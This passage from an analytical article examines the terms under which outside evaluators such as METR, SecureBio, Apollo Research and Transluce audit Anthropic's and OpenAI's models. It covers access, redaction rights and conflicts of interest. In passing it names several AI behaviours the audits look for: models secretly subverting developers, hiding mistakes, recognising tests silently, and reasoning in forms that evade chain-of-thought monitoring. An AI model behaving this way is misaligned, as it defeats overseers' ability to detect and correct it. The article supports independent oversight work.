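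SecureBio is in the first tier. It has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after that review.

This timing puts SecureBio in a difficult position because it must submit its review for approval to the company that will then decide whether to promote SecureBio. If SecureBio thinks the chapter seriously understates a risk, it can say so, but Anthropic could block the review and also keep SecureBio in the first tier. Anthropic may not intend to do either, but readers of a favourable review could not tell whether SecureBio had softened it. Under its own rules, SecureBio controls the text of its public reports, but a right of approval may still let Anthropic prevent publication without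 changing the text.

The tiers also give the least freedom to the evaluators who know the fewest secrets. In biology, Anthropic has a better reason for caution than an evaluator's inexperience, because a careless description of a gap in the safeguards could help someone build a weapon, but a right to redact would be enough to prevent that too. Anthropic could also reduce the pressure by publishing the criteria for promotion and having someone who did not write the risk report apply them.

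Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts many models that compete with Claude. Anthropic therefore has more reason to worry about ties to rivals with Hugging Face than with METR or SecureBio.

### What METR can run on the models

Employee-like access is different from white-box access, since many employees at an AI company never look at a model's activations. The published terms include METR's access to the systems that Anthropic's risk teams use, but do not specify that METR can record activations, compute gradients or fine-tune a model. Anthropic has tools for some of this, such as the activation verbalizer it used on Mythos Preview, and METR may well be able to use them.

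The exclusion of model architecture makes the question harder, and it is unclear exactly what Anthropic excluded. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early version of the Reuters story, lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic could redact. UA.News also describes architecture as something Anthropic could redact. That would allow METR to learn the details but not publish them. The later version of the Reuters story says that model architecture is off limits, so METR would never see it. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic withholds most of the architecture and can also redact any details METR comes across by accident.

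On the stricter reading, METR can still do a lot of useful work. The table gives four examples of what it might investigate.

| Question | What METR would need | Effect of hiding the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| How often do agents used inside the company hide their mistakes? | Transcripts and chains of thought | None |
| Does the company's monitoring catch sabotage? | Test accounts and the monitor's alerts | None |
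| Does a model recognise tests without saying so? | Activations, or a tool that describes them | Small, if the tool hides the layers |
| Can a new design reason at length without writing anything down? | The design, or a reliable description of it | METR could not answer directly |

For the third question, Anthropic could give METR a tool that labels positions in the network by rough depth, such as "early", "middle" and "late". METR could then train a classifier on activations without learning how many layers the model has. But it would have trouble with analyses that depend on how the layers connect, so it would not be completely free to choose its analyses.

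The fourth question is harder to avoid. Reading a chain of thought is a useful safeguard partly because current models do much of their long reasoning in text. If a developer changed the architecture so that a model passed long reasoning from step to step as numbers, the text would reveal less. METR might notice that the model solved harder problems while writing less, but other improvements could have the same effect. Anthropic could tell METR in confidence whether a model carries reasoning forward in any form other than text. This would disclose one fact about the architecture and answer the safety question.

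METR therefore has extensive outside-the-box information and probably better access to internal models than most outside evaluators have had. The published terms don't establish that it has white-box access.

### METR's own conditions

A day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms for such work. Reuters reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be transparent about redactions and limits on access. METR also said in October that outside researchers experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

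Anthropic's terms come closest to meeting the condition on transparency. METR can dispute redactions in public, and it has said that its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. The absence of a veto also helps reports come out on time, but a company can still delay a report by taking months to choose its redactions. A deadline of, say, 15 working days for the company's comments would prevent that.

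Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR in interviews, which is valuable because employees then know that doing so is part of their job. A right to private interviews would be stronger, because employees would also have a promise that their managers won't learn what they said.

The two sides seem furthest apart on the condition about code. The code that trains a model normally describes its architecture, so Anthropic could not give METR all of that code without revealing the architecture. But it could give METR the parts that generate training tasks and score the model's answers. These parts are often the most useful for finding out why a model learned to cheat, since a scoring rule that rewards cheating will be visible in a few lines of code.

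### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

Anthropic announced another embedded evaluator before METR. In September, it chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote companies' use of its AI tools. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation.

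Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. This reasonably explains the payment, but not why Anthropic chose a business partner. If Faculty reported that Claude's agents were unsafe for banks to use, Accenture's consultants would find it harder to sell Claude to them.

In October, Anthropic set out criteria for evaluators, including that they should not depend financially or operationally on the company they examine. Accenture would probably meet this criterion, since it is a huge firm with thousands of other clients. But it still has an interest in Claude's success, so a rule against dependence alone will miss some important conflicts of interest.

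The evaluators' open letter of September proposed a stricter rule. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Tom's Guide, apparently describing the same letter, says evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Faculty would fail to meet that rule as long as Accenture's joint group with Anthropic existed.

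A ban on other business would make each evaluation more credible, but it would exclude many of the largest auditing and consulting firms, which can recruit quickly and already handle confidential material for competing clients. The nonprofit evaluators have fewer people. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so the six at Anthropic were more than a tenth of its workforce. Similar teams at four more companies would bring the total to 30.

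METR's independence is not perfect either. In *Featured Research*, on its website, METR says that it takes no payment for its evaluations but has received access and free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. NPR quotes its disclosure that this gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. Some of its staff and collaborators also have close personal relationships with AI company staff, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. METR's money, at least, comes from elsewhere. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

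### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Also in October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with the METR and Redwood report on Hugging Face. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

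Both explanations could be true, since an employee could break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. The important questions are then whether the rule was reasonable and whether OpenAI would have punished the same breach if the information had gone to someone else. Outsiders can't answer them without the policy and the messages, neither of which is public, so they can't fairly conclude that OpenAI was punishing cooperation or that the employees were careless with its secrets.

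Balesni also said that during his last week at the company, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked his colleagues why they had to, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised outside auditors employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they leave other employees guessing what they may safely tell an evaluator. A written rule could remove much of the uncertainty. For example, OpenAI could promise not to discipline employees for answering an embedded evaluator's questions in good faith, except on a short list of subjects such as customer data. The evaluators will already have signed confidentiality agreements, so telling them too much by mistake would be much less damaging than a leak to a journalist or a rival.

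### OpenAI's first four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a period for responsible disclosure before publication. OpenAI had already asked, in principles published that September, that companies get time to fix what assessors find before it becomes public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

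Each of the four assessors has a different task.

| Assessor | Task | Reported access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | Selected models, earlier versions saved during training, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behaviour | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
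| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | A broader assessment of monitoring still to be agreed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |

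Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and is the only one of the four whose task clearly centres on a model's internals. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer. It also suggests that a developer can overcome the security problems of letting outsiders analyse internals when it wants the results for itself, which makes those problems a less convincing reason to refuse an auditor.

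Apollo Research is following a method it proposed in September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The evaluator tries to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. The four claims at OpenAI are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

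Working from claims gives the audit a clear result and makes it harder for a developer to offer only vague assurances. However, some claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose OpenAI's staff have used models in 10 million sessions, and Apollo checks 10,000 of them at random and finds no attempt at subversion. Even if Apollo never overlooks an attempt, it can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03%, which would still allow up to about 3,000 attempts. Apollo could improve on this by searching the sessions where an attempt would be most likely, but it would need records of all 10 million to identify them.

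METR had proposed a broad, open-ended survey of misbehaviour in a company's models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. METR can set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments, but only on one training run. If the most worrying behaviour came from a smaller run the month before, METR might never see it.

Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its findings.

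The programme still gives assessors much less than the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. In many cases, OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Slack access would be especially useful for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though thezvi says none of the four assessments is designed to check this. For example, assessors might learn from the messages that two people objected to a test result the day before the team's approval was officially recorded.

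OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to IT Pro, OpenAI also lists source code among the resources that assessors can receive, depending on the evaluation. If this includes the code that defines a model, OpenAI may be willing to show some assessors what Anthropic withholds from METR.

### The accord and the other developers

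OpenAI says its programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed. The accord calls for each company to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". It doesn't specify the depth or length of access, so a company could probably comply by paying a consultant to read its safety policies for a week. OpenAI's pilots go well beyond that, so OpenAI can comply with the accord while still breaking Altman's promise.

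Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more about embedded access than the other signatories. Google and Meta took part in METR's exercise in early 2026. Google also lent a model to the enclave trial that August but does not appear to have announced an embedded team. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, described Google's safety testing in November as a combination of automated assessments and attacks by specialist teams, and said much of the industry's testing remained in-house. The signatories' first contracts with auditors will show how much they think the accord's clause requires.

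Two California laws may eventually give AI companies less control over who evaluates them. The governor signed both in September 2026. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for such organisations. Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft parts of the bill, promotes a model in which the government would license these organisations to check whether companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, warns that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start approving whatever they are shown.

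### What trust has replaced

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI keep some safeguards and relax others.

| Safeguard | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's November pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Secure place and equipment | Kept, with company hardware and offices | Kept, with a secure on-site environment |
| Limits on information | Relaxed to broad access with a few exclusions | Kept, with a separate scope for each assessor |
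| Control over who takes part | Kept, since Anthropic chooses the organisation | Kept, and in many cases OpenAI approves individuals |
| Control over conversations | Relaxed, since staff are encouraged to share | Kept for Apollo, through approved contacts and formal confirmation |
| Control over publication | Approval replaced by narrow, disputable redactions | For Apollo, redactions that it can explain publicly |

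Anthropic seems to have relied on trust mainly where technical safeguards work badly. Device checks can't stop six people from remembering what they read, and closely supervising every conversation would have ruined much of the audit. A year of reviews gave Anthropic some reason to think METR would be careful with both the information and the conversations. Anthropic kept the stricter rule for equipment, where METR's record was weaker. Earlier in the year, METR had lost a key to an attacker and exposed a database through its own website. Neither mistake would have put Anthropic's documents at risk if the documents had stayed on Anthropic's laptops.

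Trust built this way is hard to transfer because it depends on what particular people have done. Anthropic may hesitate if four of the six leave METR and new recruits replace them. A new evaluation organisation has no such record and can get one only if a developer gives it a first chance. The tiers let it build that record in steps, but the developer decides how long each step takes.

An evaluator's good record only partly explains how much access it gets. By November 2026, METR had also worked with OpenAI repeatedly. It had tested GPT-5, reviewed the gpt-oss experiments and investigated the Hugging Face attack, and one of its staff had spent three weeks with a Redwood colleague attacking OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI still limited METR's first embedded assessment to a single training run, a month after Anthropic had given METR nearly the same access as its own risk teams.
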